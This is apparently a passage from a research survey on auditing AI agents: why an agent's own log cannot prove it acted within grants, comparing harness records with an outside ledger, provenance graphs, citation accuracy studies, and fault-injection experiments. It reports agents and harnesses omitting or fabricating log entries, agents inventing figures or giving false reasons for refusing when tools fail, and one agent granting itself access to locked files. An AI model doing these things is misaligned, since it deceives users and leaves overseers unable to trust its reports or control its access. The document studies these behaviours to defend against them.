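Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two emails, each with a valid grant. In one possible history, the agent sent those two emails and nothing else. In another, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so no sound rule can return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't help, because they protect only logged entries and the third email was never logged. To tell the two histories apart, the auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's.

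Contradicting the claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One email sent without a grant is enough to contradict it, provided the list of grants is complete for the period in which someone could have issued one. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have exposed any violation.

The argument depends on three assumptions that may fail in practice: the gateway and the authorization server record accurately, the agent's team cannot alter those records, and the agent's side may omit actions from its log but never invents them. If agents can invent entries, an email that appears only in the agent's log may never have been sent. The email to the press is still proven because the gateway also recorded its delivery. The gateway log may also be incomplete if the agent has another way to send mail, which is the same bypass that weakens mediation.

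The Monday reports also need a second record to reveal skipped runs. Suppose the wholesaler claims that its agent ran every Monday in November 2026. A skipped run leaves no entry in the agent's log, and neither does a Monday with no job scheduled. To see that one of the five runs is missing, the auditor needs a list of expected runs kept outside the agent.

### What an approval has to name

The chat window logged a confirmation of the email to the press under the user's account. But a record of only the click would look the same if the agent had displayed one attachment and sent another. An approval recorded only in the agent's own log would also look the same if nobody had clicked. By the lemma, neither record can support a claim that a person approved each email with its actual recipient and attachment.

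A grant on the authorization server closes both gaps. The server writes the grant independently of the agent and includes the recipient and the attachment's hash, which the auditor can compare with what the gateway delivered. In the one fully documented email, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered a file with the same hash four seconds later.

One grant can cover several documents for one recipient, so a person doesn't have to confirm every email separately. Zhao prefers this kind of batching, partly because people who confirm every action may stop looking closely. Even a perfect match between grant and delivery doesn't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

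### Comparing the harness's record with a second one

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used working agents to test whether a second record exposes what a hash chain can't. Five harnesses for coding agents ran fourteen short programming tasks, eight modelled on real production failures and six from a standard benchmark. Each harness wrote its usual record of the run, and the records came in five formats, from a chat log to an event database.

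Meanwhile, separate software outside the harness kept a ledger at the two points no harness can avoid. It logged every request and reply between the harness and the model, and every process started and file changed at the boundary between the harness and the machine it acts on.

After the run, a program compared the ledger with the harness's record. It classed anything missing from the record as an omission, and anything in the record without a counterpart in the ledger as a fabrication or an alteration. Each format needed a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split the record into comparable pieces, plus a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

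In the central test, one harness kept a hash-chained record of each run, and the experimenters made it falsify the record as it wrote it. It left something out in 14 runs and made something up in 14 others. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, but comparing them with the ledger flagged all 28.

That result was almost inevitable for the hash chain, which seals whatever the harness writes. The ledger's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters knew what they had falsified. Dai and colleagues therefore ran harder tests, in which the program received one record at a time with no indication of whether anyone had altered it. For 84 runs with a model from another company, they fixed all the rules before the first run. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records.

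In another test, which covered all five formats, the program caught 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exemptions named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but Dai and colleagues wrote some of them after reading the records, which makes the false alarm rate harder to interpret.

The ledger also exposed a fault nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and asked for a single call. Its record omitted both the rejected reply and the rejection, yet appeared complete. Across 365 unaltered records, the checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

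Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger in detecting altered records. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones. Yet the models named the underlying software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. A harness's record can therefore be useful for debugging but weak evidence in a dispute about what the harness did.

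A harness can also put false information into the ledger's record of model traffic by sending the model the same false information that it records. When Dai and colleagues tried this with test results, the traffic log contained the false result too, but the process log held the test program's real exit code, which exposed all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide. An operator could still rewrite the whole ledger, but the ledger can be checked against the model provider's stored copies. In one set of runs, those copies matched the ledger exactly for all 708 model calls.

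None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They tested their remedy, a ledger, on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, run by a single operator. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though a more compact format would need only slightly more space than the records themselves.

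On the Monday with the missing orders, the harness's record and an outside ledger would both hold the same 100 rows, so comparing them would reveal no discrepancy. The match would still help an investigator by showing that the agent received 100 orders and didn't invent the $32,000. The investigator would have to query the database to learn that 200 orders existed.

### Erasing content without breaking the chain

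Agent logs contain customers' names, addresses and messages, which a company may have to delete after a set time or at a customer's request. Deleting whole entries would break the hash chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the content and stores it separately from the hashed fields, which include a digest of the content but not the content itself. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The hashed fields don't change, so the chain still verifies.

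Agent Flight Recorder lets operators erase content by destroying its encryption keys, which is useful when encrypted copies exist in several places. But the recorder derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting the event's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key material. The same reasoning applies to the master secret from which the recorder derives the batch keys.

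The remaining digest can also reveal short content. Anyone with a list of customers' email addresses could hash each one and look for a match. Mixing a random value into the content before hashing, and deleting that value along with the content, would prevent this. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the EU's data protection law. They say that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining data can be linked to.

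Erasure also limits what an auditor can establish later. If the firm in Zhao's case had erased the recipients from its logs in June, an auditor in July could no longer compare grants with deliveries, and a claim the firm could once have supported would become undecidable. Zhao suggests that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, which would leave less to erase.

### What the law and the draft standards require

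Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These duties depend on what the system is for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that produces the wholesaler's sales report almost certainly would not.

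These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

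The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Two of those standards concern logs, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging events in AI systems, is the closer to completion. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Zhao found that the standard entered its final approval stage on August 28, 2026.

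Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, is meant to help companies meet the AI Act. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment. It covers which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how to protect them. Anyone who follows it must also follow parts of ISO/IEC 24970. In late September the European standards bodies still listed it as under approval. It may skip the usual final vote under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

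The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, is drafting a document on how agents prove their identity and permissions. Individual engineers first proposed it. An early version, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), set out to apply existing login and permission standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. A working group had adopted the draft by September 2026, but it is still unfinished and creates no legal duty.

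According to Zhao, the September version requires tamper-evident audit records and states that a confirmation in a local interface does not by itself authorize an action. But its seven minimum fields include the requested action and not the arguments that determine the action's effect, so a log could meet the minimum without showing who received an email.

None of the drafts Zhao could read specifies which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao proposes that future guidance ask the operators of every deployment to name a second system that logs each kind of consequential action, such as a mail gateway for emails, and to compare the two logs routinely.

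## Models and measurements of tracing an answer to its sources

If the sales director asks where the $48,750 in her email came from, an investigator can see in the audit log that the agent fetched some orders, ran an adding tool and sent a message. The investigator still has to work out which of those results the sentence in the email is based on, and this is hard when the agent has made hundreds of tool calls. Provenance systems record that connection directly, usually as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by labelled links.

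### A vocabulary for the graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, agreed on a vocabulary for such graphs in *PROV-DM* (2013), long before companies ran language-model agents. The vocabulary defines three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or a list of orders. An activity occurs over time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person or a running program, so the term is broader here than elsewhere in this field. Activities use entities and generate new ones, and one entity can derive from another.

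A process can use something that its output does not derive from. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The act of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. The standard does not specify how to establish which paint ended up in the picture. This is a bigger problem with a language model, because the prompt usually contains every tool result so far and the model "uses" all of them each time it writes a sentence.

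*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C vocabulary to the workflows of AI agents. The survey by Wang and colleagues builds a fuller graph of a run, which they call execution provenance, with two main kinds of node. Evidence units, such as a tool result, a stored note or the final answer, have content that someone can compare with other content. Execution units, such as a tool call, are events with an actor and a duration. The graph separates a call from its result, which a single log line often combines.

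### From the stored rows to the sentence

On a Monday when everything works, the graph starts with the rows in the order database. The call to "list_orders" used those rows and its arguments, the dates November 23 to 29, and generated a list of 200 orders. A call to the adding tool used the list and generated the sum, 48,750. Another query generated a row count of 200. The model then wrote "Total sales last week: $48,750". This sentence derives from the sum, and the sum and the count together support it. The call to "send_email" then used the sentence.

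Wang and colleagues define nine types of link, and each answers a different question about the run:

| Link | Example from a Monday | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The adding tool received the 200 orders | What did the harness give this step? |
| Generate | The call to "list_orders" returned the 200 orders | Which step produced this? |
| Update | A corrected report replaces the one sent at 07:00 | Which version is current? |
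| Derive | The $48,750 is the sum of the 200 order values | What is this content made from? |
| Trigger | A "database locked" error led to a second query | Why did this step happen at all? |
| Depend-on | The query's dates came from the scheduler's clock | Would the step have gone differently without this? |
| Support | The sum and the count warrant the sentence | Is there good reason to believe the claim? |
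| Contradict | The accounts ledger gives $51,200 for the same orders | Which two items cannot both be right? |
| Invalidate | A later notice reveals that Friday's orders never reached the database | What can nobody rely on any more, and since when? |

Support and Contradict have no counterpart in the W3C vocabulary, which covers how things came about and never compares what they contain.

The rows existed before the run, so no step in the graph generated them. The graph shows that the agent read them, but not whether they are correct.

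### Influence without support

A third party decides whether a tool result supports a claim by reading both and judging whether the result, if true, gives enough reason to believe the claim. How much reason is enough must be settled beforehand. Testing whether the result influenced the agent requires removing or changing the result, running the step again, and checking whether the agent behaves differently.

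Suppose the agent accepted the $32,000 because it had looked up the previous week's total, $31,500, and would otherwise have requested the second page. The old total then influenced the answer without supporting it. The accounts ledger may also support a total without having influenced the answer, if the agent never opened it.

The $32,000 derives from the 100 orders, but they don't support the claim that it is the week's total, so a careful annotator would record Derive without Support. Wang and colleagues describe the same combination when a model wrongly summarises a real passage, because the summary derives from the passage but the passage doesn't support it.

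The harness can log Use and Generate as they happen. Establishing Depend-on requires a rerun or a similar test, and because models can respond differently to the same prompt, a single rerun is weak evidence. Establishing Support always requires a judgment by a person or another model. When an agent cites a source, it only declares that the source supports the claim, and it may not have used the passage it cites. Its written reasoning is also only a declaration. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders of auditable agents to log each step and put their remaining resources into replay and a procedure for judging support. Logging every word the model produces would take more resources without providing either.

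### What a lone citation leaves out

Many reports keep only a final citation. If the Monday email ended with "Source: order database", that citation would be the same for $48,750 as for $32,000. The director could not tell from it which dates the query covered, how many rows it returned, or whether a tool or the model did the arithmetic.

A graph that keeps every link about support and derivation, but no others, still loses information. Wang and colleagues prove that many different runs produce the same graph. For example, nobody could tell from the graph whether an agent fetched all the orders on its first attempt or had to retry after an error.

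Citations also don't show everything the agent read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, draws on audits that separate the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited, and warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval. An uncited page may have shaped the answer, and may also have been a better source than the pages cited. When an uncited page supports a claim, Wang and colleagues call the omission an attribution gap. In a citation error, the agent cites a page that does not support the claim.

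### Ways to record the links

The simplest method is to give every tool result an identifier and have the model put the relevant identifier next to each claim. The harness can then reject any identifier that does not occur in the run. This catches invented sources, but the model can still put a real identifier next to an unrelated claim.

Identifiers can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this with five checks on each agent's output, including whether the source and the evidence match what the agent received. The checks don't test whether the claim is true. They also score each hand-off separately, so a long chain can lose more records than any single score shows. If each of three hand-offs preserves 90% of the records, as few as 70% could survive all three.

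For figures, a link to a whole document is too coarse. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing the reports of financial analyst agents, keeps five fields for every number. For the wrong Monday total they might read:

- Source: the figure 32,000 in the adding tool's output.
- Stated meaning: all sales, November 23 to 29, in dollars.
- Actual meaning at the source: the first 100 orders, November 23 to 29, in dollars.
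- Derivation: the sum of 100 logged order values.
- First stage where the error shows: the call to "list_orders".

The mismatch between the stated and the actual meaning exposes the mistake. However, *NumTrace* scores reports against reference answers, and nobody has a reference answer on an ordinary Monday. The wholesaler would have to learn the actual scope another way, such as from the separate row count.

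*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot interface that lets users select a cited claim in an answer to see the analysis steps and results behind it. The director could select the total and see the query and the sum.

A model can add citations while it writes, or a separate program can look for a source for each finished sentence. A citation added afterwards may be good evidence for the claim, but it shows little about how the model arrived at the claim, because the program can pick a page that the model ignored. The test data for *TRACER* (2026) link each sentence of an answer to one tool result and the relevant span within it, and label the sentence as quotation, compression or inference. A model wrote these records after receiving the correct answer, so they identify evidence for each sentence rather than what the original agent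 relied on. The labels still help a checker, because software can verify a quotation by matching the text, while an inference needs judgment.

The last method is to check whether the cited material supports the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to do this in stages. The judge first collects every passage in the agent's input that supports a given sentence. If these passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. The judge then discards passages that came without a citation, and if the rest don't fully support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input. A sentence with no citation of its own is a third kind of error. Finally, the judge keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites, and if these don't fully support it, the citations are insufficient.

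### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers usually sum up such checks in two numbers, which *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) defines as follows. Citation precision is the proportion of citations that fully or partly support the claims they accompany. Citation recall is the proportion of claims that their citations fully support. A longer Monday report with five claims shows how they differ:

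| Claim | Cited material | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales last week came to $48,750 | The query record, with all 200 orders and their sum | Fully |
| Sales rose 4% on the week before | The same query record | Partly, since it lacks the earlier week |
| Desk lamps sold best | A supplier's catalogue | No, since it lists lamps but no sales |
| Two customers cancelled large orders on Friday | None | No citation |
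| Freight prices rose 3% in November | A freight price index and an article about a port strike | The index fully, the article not at all |

The report has five citations. Three of them, two to the query record and one to the price index, give at least partial support, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Only the claims about total sales and freight prices have full support, so recall is 2/5, or 40%.

Small changes in the grading rules change these figures considerably. If partial support doesn't count, precision falls to 40%. If the grader calculates precision separately for each of the four claims with citations and averages the results, it is 62.5%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs graders to score a claim zero for recall if it needs a citation and lacks one. A grader who decided that the claim about the cancelled orders needed no citation would drop it, and recall would rise to 50%. An agent could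 also raise precision to 100% by deleting its citations to the catalogue and the article, without supporting any more claims.

ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, already reported both measures for answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. Research agents are harder to grade because they search the web many times, and one agent's notes often become another's input.

### How often citations hold up

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two earlier results for commercial systems. In DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks based on real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

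In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents with web search. For each claim and the page it cited, software checked whether the link worked, and a judge model decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the stated facts. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

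Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall for three open-source research agents, all near the top of a public ranking, on 20 tasks.

| Measurement | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 tasks | Citations whose page supports the claim | 78% to 94% |
| DRACO | 100 tasks | Citation quality | 65% for the best system |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models, queries from a pool of 130 | Citations that pass the fact check | 39% to 77% |
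| Hirsch and colleagues | 3 open-source agents, 20 tasks | Claims that their citations fully support | AI-Q 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5%, TrajectoryKit 7.1% |

The table's 2025 and 2026 results come from different systems scored under different rules, so they don't show that citations got worse. For example, the software that Onweller and colleagues wrote applies a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage, so a link that the agent meant for one sentence can fail several times. The judge also counts uncertain cases as failures.

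Their sample may also be smaller than it looks. The share of queries for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth (83.3%, 96.7% and so on), which suggests the main comparison used 30 queries per model. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but don't report how often they agreed with it. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest ones. These limitations are less likely to explain the gap between relevance and support, because it appears within the same reports from every commercial model.

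Longer searches made citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The shares with working links and relevant sources stayed above 92%, so a long list of working links is a poor reason to trust a report. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to information overload. A longer search may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

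Hirsch and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly. Graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, an Nvidia agent, and the judge gave exactly the same label in 76% of cases. That is decent with six possible labels, but it leaves about a quarter of the verdicts open to dispute. The judge read the pages saved in each run's record instead of downloading them again, so pages that had changed or moved behind a paywall could not distort the result. However, it graded only running text and skipped tables, where a sales report would put most of its figures.

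### Where the citations go wrong

These research agents are teams in which searchers collect pages, researchers write notes on them, and a lead agent, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced each faulty sentence back through the team. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final report, even though only 31% of its sampled sentences contained mistakes, compared with 71% of the researcher's. The orchestrator writes the report itself, and much of what the researcher writes never reaches it.

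About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent's reports, some citations pointed to another agent's internal notes instead of a web page. These citations would pass a check that the identifier occurs in the run, but the reader couldn't follow them. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source that did not contain it. Agents that condensed a single document made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were wrong in 3.8% of cases, compared with 62% for its summaries of several pages at once.

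This suggested two simple changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. On 50 tasks, each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%, but the standard error on each figure was three to four points, so that gain could be partly luck. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

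### What trace formats record

A company can store such links in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry divides a trace into spans, each of which covers one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each request to a model and name the details to record. Each tool call in the recorded chat history has an identifier, which an investigator can use to match the call to its result. For a document search, OpenTelemetry has fields for the query and for the identifier and score of each document found.

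An investigator can reconstruct most of the Use and Generate links from these fields, but not the Support links. A retrieved document's score reflects how well it matched the search, and the document may have played no part in the answer. Another field holds evaluation scores for a response, such as a "pass" for relevance, but doesn't connect a sentence to its evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that future formats should join such operational records to claims and to links showing what supports or contradicts each claim.

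The content may be missing too. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, makes capturing prompts and answers optional and requires software that captures them to offer an off switch, because the text may be private or too large. With capture off, the wholesaler's trace could show that the model ran at 07:00 but omit the orders and the sentence sent to the director.

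The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry marks the model-call conventions as "Development" and has moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. Two agents on different versions may therefore record different parts of the same kind of run.

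Research has similar gaps. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found few systems that combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims and diagnosing failures. The systems they compared do not report tamper-evident traces. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final answer, and none supplies correct labels for more than two of the nine types of link. They built the collection by following citations from 15 starting works, without a second independent coder, so they may have missed some work.

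Better benchmarks will be hard to build, because two careful people can draw different graphs of the same run. One might record that the agent's answer depended on the previous week's total, while the other might think the agent would have accepted $32,000 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring individual links and giving less weight to the ones annotators disagree on.

### When the source itself is wrong

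All these measures treat the source as correct. If Friday's orders never reached the database, a report that cites the database for its total can score 100% on precision and recall and still be wrong. Citations might do harm, because a reader who sees a working link to a relevant record may stop doubting the figure. Onweller and colleagues warn of a "false sense of trust" for this reason.

The objection is sound if a citation is meant to prove a claim true. A more informative citation would reduce the danger in some cases. "200 of 200 orders, November 23 to 29" gives the director more information than "Source: order database", and on the Monday with the missing page it would have read "100 of 200". But only an independent source, such as the accounts ledger, would reveal the lost Friday orders.

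Provenance is also useful after someone finds an error. Suppose the company discovers in January that the database has been losing Friday's orders since November. With recorded Derive links, it can follow the bad data forward to every weekly total and forecast that used it and correct only those, instead of rechecking everything the agent has produced since November.

This forward search is likely to fail where an agent has stored its conclusions. A saved note such as "late November was weak" may shape the agent's reports for months. Wang and colleagues compared seven memory systems for agents and found that none fully supported handling conflicts between stored items or checking those items against evidence.

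## Experiments that break tools on purpose to see what agents report

On the Monday with the missing orders, the agent could have noticed the gap and told the sales director. To find out how often agents do that, researchers break tools on purpose, a method called fault injection, and compare what the agent writes with what happened. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) traces the method to research on dependable computers and to companies that cause small failures in their own live services to find weaknesses before customers do. Those engineers measure whether a system recovers, and researchers testing an agent can also check whether it describes the run accurately.

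### How researchers break a tool

The experimenter puts a small program between the agent and its tools. The program lets most calls through, but at a chosen call, such as the first query to the orders table, it returns an error or a damaged result. The experimenter also decides whether the fault is transient and may clear when the agent tries again, or is persistent and returns the same damage every time.

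Researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to a fault by running the same task with and without it, but only if they repeat the runs often enough, because agents' results vary even when nothing is wrong. When Kraishan ran the same model on the same task twice with working tools, the two runs left the test environment in the same final state only 63.3% of the time.

### Nine faults in a working file system

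Kaynar and colleagues designed their test environment, RetryRealistic, to produce faults like those on a real computer. It gives agents real files, small SQL databases, a local web server and a command line limited to 24 commands. To create a permission fault, for example, the researchers remove read permission from a file, so the refusal comes from the operating system. Each of the 30 tasks needs two to seven tool calls and has another route to the answer that an agent can find if it looks.

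Four models ran each task three times under every fault that applied to it, for 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the known answer.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result, marked as a success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
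| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

An agent that gets a permission error has little data to calculate a figure from, but it can still add up half a table of orders. The 38.3% probably understates the danger of partial data, because the fault had no effect in 101 of the 324 runs it is based on. In those runs, either the agent never made the targeted call or the call returned something the software could not damage, such as a single row.

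Kaynar and colleagues also put answers that state no result, and runs that produced no answer, in the honest failures column, so some of the agents counted as honest may only have run out of steps.

The high rate for permission errors also depends on a test rule that barred agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted that rule, DeepSeek-V4 repaired the files and its share of correct answers on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the share for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, rose only from 0% to 4.2%. An operator may not welcome the repair, since an agent that grants itself access to a locked file is overriding someone's decision.

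Across all faults, 17.3% of runs ended in fabrication. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Task success did not reliably predict how often a model fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

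In Kaynar and colleagues' data, the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. This supports their conclusion that the type of fault matters more than the model, but neither explains much. The rest of the variance comes from other things, presumably including the task and chance.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues attribute the high rate for partial data to silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts a damaged result without questioning it. A rival explanation is that agents make up figures when several retries have failed and few steps remain.

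Fault type explains at least part of the link between retrying and fabrication. On persistent faults, agents that retried the failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried it three or more times. These retry counts cover only calls that visibly failed. A partial result never visibly fails, so every run with partial data falls in the low-retry group and raises that group's fabrication rate. For permission and login errors alone, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

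A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers broke the same tool at the same point in the same 27 tasks, and changed only what the agent received. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the agent received a misleading partial result, 19.8% when it received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it received a plain statement that the data was unavailable. The content of the reply must therefore have caused most of the gap between 35.2% and 16.0%.

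The effect varied by model, however. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in none when it returned a message that there was no data. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still fabricated answers in 33% of runs after the no-data message, down from 37% with partial data.

Agents rarely questioned a damaged result. In 554 of the 609 runs in which they received partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would have returned the same damaged data. In the wholesaler's Monday example, a second query would have returned the same 100 orders, and the matching totals might have looked like confirmation. To find the gap, the agent would have to ask a different question, such as how many orders there are.

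### A lookup that cannot succeed

In RetryRealistic, an agent can often find the answer somewhere else. Sethi and colleagues removed that possibility to isolate the choice between admitting failure and making something up. Each of their 1,024 items asks for one exact value from an invented company system, such as the balance of a bank account. The model has to call a tool, which is a stub (a stand-in program) that returns the same unusable reply on every attempt. The accounts are fictional, so the model can't know the balance from its training either.

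A judge model then checks whether the response gives a value, whether it warns that the value may be wrong, and whether any reason it gives for declining matches what the tool returned. These checks produce four labels. Suppose the tool reports success but returns "#Zx!!" as the balance:

| Label | Gives a value? | What makes it this label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | No | The stated reason is true | "The account service returned an unreadable value" |
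| Unfaithful refusal | No | The stated reason is false | "I am not able to access account balances" |
| Hedged answer | Yes | It carries a warning | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted" |
| Fabrication | Yes | It carries no warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30" |

The main results cover 688 items and give the rates of dishonest answers, counting fabrications and unfaithful refusals together. In the other 336, the question asks for something the tool doesn't offer, so a refusal that cites the tool's limits is true. In a sample that a person also checked, the judge labelled ten such refusals unfaithful, and the person disagreed with all ten.

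The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with two prompts. The deployment prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, and the neutral prompt left that instruction out. Each percentage in the table comes from 86 items.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, deployment prompt | Dishonest, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
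| Corrupted text | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A reply without the needed field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Server error, declared | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout, declared | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The two zeros come from 172 trials, so the true rate could still be around 2%. Even so, the contrast with the silent failures is large. Nearly all the dishonest answers were fabrications. The judge found only one response out of 5,111 that passed on a value with a warning.

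The published rates, including the 45.3%, combine answers that repeat "[REDACTED]" as the balance with answers that invent a figure such as $4,182.30. A customer who sees "[REDACTED]" will know that something has gone wrong, but an invented figure would deceive her. The placeholder is more dangerous when a program reads the answer, because the program may store it as data.

Truncated replies were the safest silent failure here, while partial results were the most dangerous fault in RetryRealistic. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the one value the question asked for, so the gap was visible, whereas Kaynar and colleagues removed some of the rows or scaled the numbers, which left the agent with material for a plausible answer. A missing page of orders is like the second case, so the 38.3% from Kaynar and colleagues is the better guide to the Monday report.

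Sethi and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with three other models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Fabrication again rose when the prompt told the model to rely on the tool, this time by 6 to 17 points, and the smaller models fabricated more. The judge for the main results came from the same family as the model it graded, and a single annotator checked 30 items in the final human check, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ordering.

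### What nine frameworks tell the model

Many companies build agents on a framework, a package of ready-made agent code that comes with its own prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks in fixed, dated versions. None of the prompts tells the model what to do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result.

The researchers then tested three of the prompts as shipped. Dishonest answers made up 12.1% of responses with the smolagents prompt, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 24.7% with CrewAI's. The smolagents figure isn't directly comparable, because the researchers replayed a single turn for the other two instead of letting the agent run. CrewAI's prompt has the strongest instruction to give a final answer, which may explain its higher rate, but three prompts are too few to establish this.

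An audit of prompts covers only part of a framework, because the framework's code may still catch an error and stop the run before the model sees anything. But if a tool fails without raising an error, the code can't catch the failure, and the model could learn only from the prompt that "I could not retrieve this" is an acceptable answer.

### Whether agents notice at all

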